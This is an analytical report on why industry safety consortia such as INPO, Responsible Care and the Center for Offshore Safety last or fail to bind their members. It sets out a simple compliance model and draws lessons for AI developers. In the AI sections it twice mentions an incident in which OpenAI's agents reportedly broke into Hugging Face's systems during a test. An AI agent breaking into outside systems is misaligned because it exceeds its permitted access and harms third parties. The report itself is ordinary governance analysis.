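# What makes industry safety consortia for AI durable or toothless

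## What an industry safety body is and why cooperation breaks down

A safety consortium is a body that competing firms set up and fund to reduce a danger that their industry creates. American nuclear operators founded one after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. American chemical makers launched a program of safety codes some years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Such bodies do work that most people expect of a government regulator, such as writing rules, checking on firms or sharing news of what went wrong. But their members remain rivals and can usually leave when they like.

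These bodies differ mainly in how much they can demand of a member. The weakest form is a pledge, a public promise that nobody checks. Members of an information-sharing club exchange reports of accidents, threats and remedies. AI companies share safety information this way through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit founded in 2023. A standards body defines good practice and may certify the firms that follow it, but a firm can decline the standard and stay in business. The strongest form is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that writes binding rules for its members and punishes breaches, usually under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

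Real bodies don't always fit a single step. The nuclear operators' body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects and grades plants much as an SRO would but relies mostly on peer pressure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly modeled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but they plan to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

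### Lasting and mattering

An industry safety body can survive for many years and have little effect, as the chemical makers' program, Responsible Care, did through its first decade. In this report, a durable body is one that keeps its members, its flow of information and its influence on their conduct over many years. A toothless body is one whose members can ignore its rules without consequence, however long it lasts.

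An outsider can easily tell whether a safety body is surviving by counting its members and the reports they file each year, and by checking whether the largest firms still belong. Its influence is harder to judge because the obvious signs are ambiguous. If a body has penalized nobody in ten years, its members may be following the rules, or its staff may never have checked. A rise in reports may come from more accidents or from a greater willingness to report them. The best evidence comes from comparing a measured safety result, such as injuries or toxic emissions, between members and similar firms outside the body, over a period that begins before the body existed.

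Studies of this kind are rare. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, complain that scholars often start from a problem an institution might solve and conclude that the institution must be solving it, a habit the sociologist Mark Granovetter called "bad functionalism". They try to avoid this in their own study, which explains a good deal about how a body can last without having much effect on safety.

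### Why rivals band together

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. A town next to a chemical plant does not know how well the operators maintain the valves, and neither do most investors. So when one firm has an accident, people revise their opinion of the whole industry. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishing ground that any one boat can damage. A careful firm cannot easily escape the shared reputation by publishing its own record, because outsiders have no comparable figures from its rivals. Activists may even single it out, since it is now the one firm they can scrutinize.

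Barnett and King put numbers on the effect. They took 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, all of which had injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal itself as too extreme. For each accident they measured how far the share prices of the *other* firms strayed from their expected path over the following five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care at the end of 1989, the figure was about 1.1 percent. After that it was negligible. (The firm that actually had the accident lost about 1.4 percent, taking the whole period together, so in the bad years a rival's accident hurt nearly as much as one's own.)

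The 0.3 percent figure is the least reliable of these, because only about 4 percent of the firm-and-accident pairs date from before Bhopal. Any before-and-after comparison in a single industry may also pick up something else that changed at the same time. Barnett and King tested one obvious alternative explanation, that the public was forgetting Bhopal, and found that the number of days since the disaster had no significant effect.

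Accidents at member firms now did less harm to other firms, but members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. A firm could therefore get the same protection without joining or paying anything.

The calm did not require safer plants either, since earlier studies had found that members were not cutting pollution any faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggest that the program worked through outreach, with members giving thousands of plant tours, talking to local officials, and sharing information quickly when something went wrong. They did not observe this communication directly, so their explanation is a plausible inference. If it is right, an industry safety body can benefit its members for years while leaving the danger roughly unchanged.

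The threat of government action gives firms a second reason to band together. Legislators and regulators also find it hard to tell firms apart, or find it easier to treat them alike. The US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. An industry may avoid such measures if it can persuade legislators that it polices itself. Lenox notes that the chemical makers' trade association gave this as one of its reasons for starting Responsible Care. Here too, every firm benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent the legislation.

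### Free riders and eager joiners

A firm free rides when it benefits from other firms' safety efforts without making its own. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group gets a good whether or not they helped provide it, each member does best by leaving the work to others, so a group of any size will provide too little of the good or none. On this view, voluntary safety bodies should be rare.

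Industry safety bodies do exist, and so do many older arrangements like them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people who had managed shared fisheries, forests and water supplies for long periods without a government or private owner. She argued that they succeeded because they could negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. Lenox recounts that fishermen in some New England lobster communities enforced limits by cutting the buoys off the traps of anyone who took too much.

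The law forbids a modern trade association to destroy a rival's property. American antitrust law also forbids members to act together to boycott a competitor or raise its costs, and even fines may draw the attention of antitrust officials. The association can still use penalties that firms accept by choosing to belong, but a firm that dislikes them can resign. Some sociologists argue that shame and professional norms can replace formal penalties. Lenox doubts this because of the chemical industry's record in the early 1990s, but that is one industry with a large and very mixed membership, so its record can't establish whether shame and norms would work in others.

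Firms that join a safety program can weaken it, as can free riders that stay out. Membership reassures neighbors and, after an accident, gives the firm's lawyers some evidence of diligence. Those benefits are worth most to the firms with the worst records. If the program admits anyone who signs and never checks, it will tend to attract the firms that most need its good name, a problem economists call adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a firm joins, because the protection gives it less reason to be careful.

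Lenox sorts firms by whether they join and whether they do the work. Leaders do both. In chemicals these were mostly large companies with a great deal at stake in the industry, such as Dow and DuPont. Laggards join and do nothing, free riders do neither, and a few loners run a clean operation but stay out, in some cases because associating with other members might hurt their reputation. The laggards worry him most because they make membership less valuable to the leaders, and his remedy is to expel them. In a comparison of four trade-association programs covering more than 4,000 firms, he and Jennifer Nash found that the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Four programs is a small sample, and the link to expulsion is their conjecture about why the programs differed, though it fits his argument about laggards.

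### When keeping the rules pays

A small piece of algebra makes it easier to see what each of these forces does. Take one firm and hold fixed what all the others do. Write

- c for the cost of complying with the rules,
- v for the firm's own share of the loss that its compliance averts,
- p for the chance that somebody finds a breach,
- B for what the firm loses by expulsion or exit (reputation, perhaps, or insurance that only members can buy),
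- S for a penalty that it cannot escape by leaving, such as a government fine.

If the firm complies, it pays c and gains v. If it breaks the rules, it saves c and forgoes v, but with probability p it loses B and S. The benefit it draws from other firms' efforts is the same in both cases and drops out. So the firm gains by keeping the rules when

v + p(B + S) ≥ c.

This is the compliance condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has ten equal firms. Each firm's compliance costs it 10 and averts an expected loss of 30 that would otherwise fall equally on all ten, so v, the benefit to each firm, is 3. If all ten comply, each receives 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. If one firm quietly stops complying while the other nine continue, it receives 27 and pays nothing. If only one firm complies, it pays 10 to receive 3. Each firm is therefore better off by 7 if it defects,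 whatever the others do, but if they all defect, each gains zero instead of 20.

The body has to make up that 7. If it is voluntary, S is zero and it needs pB ≥ 7, so membership must be more valuable when inspection is poor. If inspectors find half of all breaches, B must be at least 14. If they find a tenth, B must be at least 70, which is seven times the cost of compliance and more than three times what the whole scheme is worth to a member. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King compares actual programs and reaches much the same two requirements, putting a direct sanction first and impartial checking second.

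If the members threatened to abandon the whole scheme on catching anyone cheating, the threat would be hard to believe. The cheat would lose 20 in every later round, which looks like enough to deter cheating, but the nine honest firms would still gain 17 each by carrying on without the cheat.

The threat of a law can work better, at least for some firms. Legislators might threaten to impose a rule costing every firm 12 unless at least eight of the ten comply voluntarily. If exactly eight do, each of them knows that the law will follow if it defects. Complying is then worth 3 plus 12 to each of the eight, more than the cost of 10, so they need no penalty. The other two firms benefit without complying. Lenox reports a formal argument of this kind by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Na Li Dawson, and it may help explain why a core of large chemical firms kept Responsible Care going while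 others did little.

The number of firms also matters. With three equal firms instead of ten, each bears a third of the loss, so v is 10. That covers the cost of compliance, so the body needs no penalty. A single large firm that bears a third of its industry's losses would also comply without a penalty, which is one way to understand the leaders in Lenox's scheme.

This result depends on c staying at 10. When firms race for customers, the cost of a safety measure includes the business a firm loses while it waits for test results and its rivals do not. Suppose this raises c to 25. Compliance by all three firms is still worthwhile, since each would receive 30 and pay 25, but each now gains 15 by defecting.

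| | c | v | Gap to fill (c − v) | B needed if inspectors find half of breaches | B needed if they find a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms | 10 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| Three firms | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three firms in a race | 25 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 150 |

The kind of danger also affects v. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, points out that competition already pushes firms to fix frequent, visible faults, because customers notice them and leave. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers in the short term. Also, v includes only losses that reach the firm, so harm to people who have no claim on the firm, or damage beyond what would bankrupt it, adds little or nothing to v. A body might therefore satisfy the compliance condition perfectly and still have much laxer rules than the public would want.

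AI companies now face this problem because they are racing. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. The companies also have reason to treat one another's failures as their own. Anthropic's chief executive urged them to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

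### When staying pays

So far the firm has had two choices, to comply or to cheat. A member of a voluntary body can also leave. It then saves c, forgoes v and loses B for certain, so complying beats leaving only when

v + B ≥ c.

In the industry of ten firms, that means B must be at least 7. This is a weaker demand than the compliance condition, which required at least 14 even with fairly good inspection. If B is 10 and inspectors find half of all breaches, a firm loses 7 on balance by complying, 10 by leaving, and an expected 5 by staying and cheating. So the firm keeps its membership, attends the meetings and ignores the rules, as does every other firm in its position. In a voluntary body, cheating is never a worse choice than leaving, because a cheat only risks losing what a leaver is certain to lose. This is probably the simplest reason toothless bodies can last so long.

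Better inspection solves that problem. Once inspectors find 70 percent of breaches, cheating costs as much as complying. But if B is only 5, complying still costs 7, while cheating costs at most 5 even if inspectors find every breach, so no firm will comply. If the inspections are themselves a nuisance, firms will start to resign, and the body will lose its members without having made any of them comply. Fines don't help, because a member can resign rather than pay a fine larger than B.

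Barnett and King noticed the same bind in practice: a program may need weak enforcement to attract members and the appearance of firm enforcement to keep outsiders' respect. B can also shrink, because each laggard the public discovers makes the badge worth less to the firms that earned it. Those firms, which the body most needs to keep, then lose less by leaving. The body can lighten its rules until they cost no more than v + B, or it can try to make membership worth more. Failing that, it needs an S, a penalty that still applies after a firm leaves, and in most industries only a government can impose one.

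## Inspection and peer pressure in nuclear power

According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), every US utility with a nuclear plant belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in April 2026. INPO cannot fine a member or close a reactor. It works mainly by inspecting plants closely and then embarrassing the chief executives of poorly performing ones in front of their peers.

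In March 1979, part of the core melted in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That October, the first recommendation of President Carter's commission of inquiry was that the industry set and police its own standards in addition to meeting strict federal ones. In December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Much of what outsiders know about INPO's methods comes from *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in which the official commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

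The utilities had a lot to lose. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that they ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978, and that 97 plants were cancelled. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that each operator was now "a hostage of every other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that remark. Officials told Rees that the utilities had behaved like separate islands before the accident. Ellis gives much of the credit for uniting them to William Lee of Duke Power and to an ultimatum that every operator must join.

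Companies that share a reputation can also protect it by keeping quiet about problems. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. A common interest in the industry's reputation therefore doesn't guarantee a common interest in safety. INPO's founders needed an arrangement in which fixing the plants was the easiest way to protect that reputation.

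INPO's founders gave it no lobbying work. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that they first considered appointing outsiders to its board, but chose utility executives because they concluded that the industry would not accept the authority of a board with outsiders. The president comes from outside the industry. By 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid according to the number of reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they inspected.

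### The two-year cycle

Around 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, the institute fully inspected each of 66 nuclear sites, with 104 reactors in total, every 24 months. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were working nuclear employees who joined for that one inspection. None of these borrowed peers could come from the utility under inspection.

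The plant first sends in its records. The team spends two weeks analyzing them, then two weeks on site. Inspectors watch maintenance work, observe operators handling emergencies on a simulator and, where they can, attend the startup or shutdown of a reactor. They also look at measures such as workers' total radiation exposure. INPO discourages checklists because it does not want managers to aim to tick boxes. Field notes from one 1985 inspection instead record a broad objective, such as active supervision, then what the team saw, then a recommendation. The inspector recommended that managers get out and watch the work more often.

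The team spends a week writing up its findings, and perhaps another reviewing them with INPO's president, then presents them in person to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. The plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At the time of the commission's study, about 40 percent of plants were getting a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

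Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them the grades of every site. One executive told Rees that the best performers come first and "kind of puff up", the middle group sits passively, and those at the bottom look uneasy while the others discuss their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". Anyone whose plant has a grade of 4 has to explain himself on the spot. The others may offer to lend him staff, since his plant endangers theirs. At the larger dinner that follows, INPO congratulates the plants graded 1 and does not mention the rest.

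Peer pressure gets the people who run large companies to pay attention to their reactors. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Attendance at the meeting on grades was mandatory, and when the head of INPO phoned, he said, "you call him back immediately".

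The inspected plant then has to list what it will do about each problem. INPO pays closer attention to poor performers and may bring the next full inspection forward or send a small team to check on progress. It also posts useful lessons, without the plant's name, on a private website for the whole industry.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, charges utilities less to insure plants with good INPO grades. It covers damage to the utilities' own plants and the cost of power interruptions. A utility that leaves INPO must tell NEIL at once and show how it will arrange equivalent oversight. The commission understood that NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing that utility's cover, though no utility had tried to leave INPO. A utility that lost its cover would have little chance of finding another insurer, because NEIL underwrites essentially all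 of this insurance in the United States, according to the rating agency AM Best, whose assessment appears in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

INPO does well on both of the quantities in the compliance condition that a voluntary body can influence. The threat of losing insurance cover makes B, what a member loses through expulsion or exit, very large for any utility. A careless member also pays a little more in premiums every year, without anyone having to expel it. Two-week visits by 20 people who know the work make p, the chance that somebody finds a breach, much higher than it would be under signed promises.

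A mutual also gives each utility a financial reason to care about the others' safety, because members share the cost of one another's claims. Trout points out that an ordinary commercial insurer covered the operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, and the accident happened anyway. He takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at getting members to police one another. One accident can't establish that, and he also reports evidence that the insurer made a real effort to monitor its customers.

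### Why the grades stay inside the industry

INPO at first sent its written report on each plant to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these early reports and found them tactful. He concluded that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives, who also funded INPO, worried about where the reports might end up. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis told the Deepwater Horizon commission that this made discussions more candid.

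The chief executives still see one another's grades in a closed room, but sharing a grade is less risky for a company than sharing 50 pages of detail. The grades are enough to create peer pressure, because a chief executive who learns that his plant is a 4 and his neighbor's is a 1 will feel the difference without reading the neighbor's report. He needs a frank report only on his own plant.

Some information reaches outsiders by agreed routes. INPO meets the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year to discuss trends, and it notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. NEIL may look at the grades in INPO's office at least once a year, though it may not take copies. (In the 1980s it saw more. Philadelphia Electric, for one, had to let NEIL have every inspection report as a condition of insurance.)

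The public sees none of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little skepticism and has asked how an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders cannot test the accusation by comparing the grades with later events. The secrecy matters more now that Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, has defended a plan to reduce federal inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

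### Peach Bottom

Embarrassment does not work on an executive who refuses to be embarrassed. INPO met this problem in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that belonged to Philadelphia Electric and several co-owners. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors. The letter became public after the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

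In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that performance was declining and that managers would not confront bad work. A year later they rated the plant a 5. Pate found the company's leaders defensive, so he followed up with a special letter, a visit by a small team and a private meeting in Philadelphia. The NRC was making very similar complaints. By October 1986 the plant had improved slightly, to a 4.

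On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on duty. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers first told the company's managers about the sleeping, and when that had no result, they told the NRC. People the company later interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

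INPO's teams had documented the slack supervision behind these problems for more than two years. They had not discovered the sleeping, probably because people tend to stay awake during an inspection. The engineers were with the operators on every shift and saw what inspectors missed during a two-week visit.

The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. In his letter, Pate attributes it to the reports of sleeping. His version is more convincing because he had every reason to credit INPO and didn't. By his chronology, Peach Bottom got a grade of 5 around the beginning of 1986 and was still operating that spring, which also casts doubt on the commission's statement that a 5 triggers a shutdown.

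INPO became more effective once the plant was closed. It formed a panel of five people from the industry, at the chief executive's request, to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without reviewing it properly with the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the directors that the plan might well get the NRC's permission to restart, but that it changed nothing fundamental at headquarters and the improvements would not last. INPO inspected the plant again in September and rated it 5 again. When the team presented its results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganized the company.

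Pate's letter of January 11, 1988, was the final step. He called the crews' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the chairman of the NRC and the plant's co-owners. The co-owners all belonged to INPO.

Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group TMIA. In March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations and announced that its chief executive would retire (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). The NRC also fined the company, and an NRC letter (1988) to a state official described the fine as the largest ever for a utility.

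Trout, relying on Rees, says INPO arranged the dismissals by leaking damning information to the NRC. INPO may have shared information with the NRC informally, but Pate's letter was not a leak, because he told the company in writing who should see it and sent copies for every director.

It seems unlikely that either INPO or the NRC could have done this alone. INPO had warned the company for more than two years while the plant was running, and the same people stayed in charge. The NRC could impose a shutdown, which a company could not escape by leaving INPO. The shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million by late January 1988. But a regulator that closes a plant still has to decide what would justify reopening it. NRC officials had their own doubts about the company's plan, and INPO gave the directors a detailed case, from people in their own industry, that the company's top executives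 were the problem.

### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. They ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the commission reports that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. An index that INPO compiles from measures of output and unplanned stoppages almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

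These trends cover the whole industry, and the first began before INPO did. Taylor and Wolak show the reactors' output climbing from less than half of capacity in the early 1970s. In a more careful study, which Taylor and Wolak cite, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) recorded how long every US plant ran between stoppages. They then estimated the chance that a plant that had run without trouble so far would have an unplanned outage in the next stretch of time. That chance was already falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and most at the plants that had been the worst.

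One would expect this if pressure on the laggards worked, but also if the worst plants had partly been unlucky and their luck returned to normal. The study also dates the change to the accident, which changed federal regulation as well as leading to INPO.

In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled the effect of INPO's work on the nation's reactors and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Researchers can use a model to show how inspections might improve plant operation and to estimate roughly how large the effect would be if the model's assumptions hold, but they can't check the estimate against the same plants without INPO, because no such plants exist.

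That is the main difficulty with all the evidence. In the chemical industry some firms joined the safety program and others stayed out, so researchers could compare the two. Every nuclear utility joined INPO. Meanwhile several other things were pushing in the same direction:

- The NRC tightened its oversight after the accident.
- An industry research institute developed common safety guidelines and better ways of detecting faults.
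- Mergers put the plants under more experienced managers, and the number of companies operating them fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012.
- State regulators, and later wholesale electricity markets, rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running.

Taylor and Wolak still consider INPO a major cause of the improvement, which is plausible given how detailed its work was. But France, where plants shared standard designs and a single owner ran many of them, reached high efficiency significantly earlier. Consolidation and standard procedures might therefore have produced some of the American gains even without the gradings and private meetings.

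The absence of another American core meltdown since Three Mile Island is only weak evidence that reactors became safer. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had about a 10 percent chance of falling in the first 500. The evidence is weaker still because the utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, so the period before INPO was bound to contain one.

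One plant also came close to a serious accident. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant, as the one at Three Mile Island did.

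This damage developed over years. Boric acid deposits built up on the lid through several refueling shutdowns, and the operator, FirstEnergy, neither cleaned it fully nor inspected it properly. During that time, INPO's teams visited on their regular schedule and the NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant. In late 2001 the NRC wanted FirstEnergy to check the nozzles by the end of the year, but the company persuaded it to wait until February. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

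So both layers of inspection failed at once, and for related reasons, since each depended largely on what the company's own staff recorded and were willing to show. Davis-Besse also shows a weakness in the usual evidence for INPO's success, because a plant that puts off an awkward inspection produces more electricity that year and so looks better when judged by output. Taylor and Wolak worry about the same incentive on days when power prices are very high, when an owner could make a lot of money by running a reactor it should shut down.

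### An INPO for oil

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The commission that investigated the disaster recommended stronger federal regulation and a safety institute like INPO, founded by the oil companies. The companies could easily afford one, and the accident had shown that a single careless company could hurt them all.

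The commissioners knew that the oil industry could not copy the nuclear model exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few designs. Oil companies drill in different waters and rock formations with changing equipment, and they rely on contractors who move from one company to another. They also have technical secrets, and a senior federal regulator warned that they might resist inspections that showed rivals their methods. Oil executives wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

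The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and was also its main lobby group. Industry representatives had told the commission that API's safety standards were becoming a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations. API had also fought for years against a rule that would have required every offshore company to have a complete safety-management system.

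API itself founded the new body, the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center accredits outside firms to audit companies' safety-management systems, issues certificates and guidance, and collects and publishes information about accidents, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56* (2025). Federal rules have required such systems since the disaster and give the Center a role in how they are audited. The regulations in the eCFR define an accreditation body as an independent organization that the regulator approves to assess auditors. API describes the Center's work as "backed by API's standards development process", the connection that the commission wanted to avoid.

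The Center resembles INPO less than its origin suggests. A chief executive learns from a certificate only that his company has passed, but he can learn from an INPO grade how many other utilities did better. Accredited auditors examine whether a company has a sound system for managing safety, while INPO's inspectors also watch how people behave in the control room.

Opinions of the Center's results are moderately favorable but rest on little measurement. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, praises the Center's contribution to offshore safety. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the Center with strengthening safety management and spreading good practice, but finds that it has not gathered enough data to judge whether the industry is safer. Reporting is voluntary, and some companies care more about confidentiality than about complete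 reports. The Center's members accounted for only 78 percent of activity in federal offshore waters in 2024, and that figure does not measure the share of accidents they report.

The same blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, argues that all operators should report to an organization that has no ties to an advocacy group and audits the data, and that the companies responsible for the more serious incidents should be publicly named. Official figures have not filled this gap. MMA, the agency that absorbed the federal offshore regulator, admits in its *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) that earlier tables mixed operators' own reports with other data without making clear which was which. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates at members and similar non-members, starting from before the Center existed, so its effect on accidents remains unknown.

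The oil industry didn't reproduce INPO, even though it had a visible disaster and ample money. Its trade secrets and the variety of its operations may explain this, as the commission feared. But the industry also gave the job to its own lobby group against explicit advice, so we can't tell from the Center whether a properly independent copy would have worked.

### What AI companies share with the utilities

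In the subtitle of his 2015 talk, Ellis asked why self-regulation works in nuclear power and why no one can replicate it. He answered that the utilities had gone through one transforming event, served separate regions, ran essentially identical technology and had no secrets to protect. Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

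Competition is the most obvious difference between the two industries, and it probably makes INPO's use of inspectors from other companies the hardest part to transfer to AI. When INPO began, a utility usually had a monopoly in its region and sold power at regulated prices, so an engineer from Georgia could use what he learned at a plant in Pennsylvania without taking customers from that plant. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI company would see training methods and unreleased models that his employer would want to copy. An AI body could use permanent staff or independent evaluators instead, but it would lose the knowledge that inspectors bring back to their own companies.

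However, many reactors now sell their power in competitive markets rather than as monopolies, and their owners are still INPO members. By the time those markets opened, the utilities had been comparing grades for over a decade, and their insurance depended on INPO. This suggests that a well-established body can survive competition, but it is less reassuring for a new AI body. Several new reactor companies, which never acquired the older utilities' habits, have been slow to join INPO.

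AI models also change faster than power plants. Most American reactors have been running for decades, and INPO can compare each one with its own past. AI companies use broadly similar techniques, so inspectors could learn to recognize common faults, but an inspection every 24 months would miss several generations of models.

It is harder to say whether AI has had a visible disaster of its own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive told AI companies much the same thing that the head of Detroit Edison had told utilities after Three Mile Island. Unlike the utilities at that time, however, the AI companies were not facing the loss of their industry's future.

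In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of any major accident, with payment due only afterwards. Trout observes that the operators did not create an effective mutual insurer or an effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If AI companies are similar, a rule that spreads the cost of a catastrophe among them may do little until one has happened.

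Trout expects a comparable disaster in AI to damage every developer's reputation, perhaps badly enough to halt the industry for a generation. Taylor and Wolak's comparison of nuclear power with banking gives a reason to doubt this. The public could consider closing every nuclear plant because there are other ways to make electricity, but it cannot do without banks. Bankers therefore had less to fear from one another's recklessness and did much less to restrain it. Trout notes that American administrations of both parties increasingly regard AI as critical to the economy and national security. As AI becomes more indispensable, its developers become more like banks, which can expect a rescue after a disaster.

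Researchers disagree about how much of this should discourage imitation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on nuclear power and aviation and conclude that voluntary bodies can make good use of AI companies' expertise. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field and argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI.

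Some parts of INPO would be fairly easy to copy in AI. There are only a handful of leading developers, so gathering their chief executives would be easier than gathering those of the utilities, and telling one that his company came last doesn't require anyone to reveal a trade secret. Insurance would be harder to copy. NEIL covers damage to the utilities' own plants, which they would want to insure anyway. The worst harm from an AI model would probably fall on other people, and a company has less reason to buy insurance against that, especially if the claims would exceed everything it owns. Trout would like the major developers to form their own mutual insurer, but he doesn't expect them to do so unless the law requires it.

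## Penalties and outside certification in chemicals and garment factories

The chemical industry's response to Bhopal was much less strict than the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island. Responsible Care, which the manufacturers' trade association adopted in October 1989, sent no inspectors into plants, and no insurer would drop a company for ignoring it. But there is much better evidence on its results than on INPO's, because some chemical companies belonged and others didn't, and since 1987 federal law has required all but the smallest plants to report their toxic emissions.

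### What members promised

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made its Responsible Care program a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the program's ten principles and six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, relations with neighbors and the handling of products after sale.

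The codes specified what a company had to set up but let it choose its own goals. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Members could "move at the pace that's right for them", as one of the association's publications put it. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and let its Responsible Care committee see the names of the companies that lagged.

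The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled nobody in the first decade. In 1998 one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of executives from the member companies, whose dues funded the association. A company that resigned would still benefit from the association's lobbying, and antitrust law made the board wary of formal penalties.

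Some companies reportedly resigned when the committee began to press them. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the program and circulate the list among them, which made the program more like INPO's system of peer pressure. Until then, a member that did nothing had little chance of being found out and almost none of losing its membership. In the compliance condition, p(B + S) was close to zero, so one would expect a company to do only what paid for itself.

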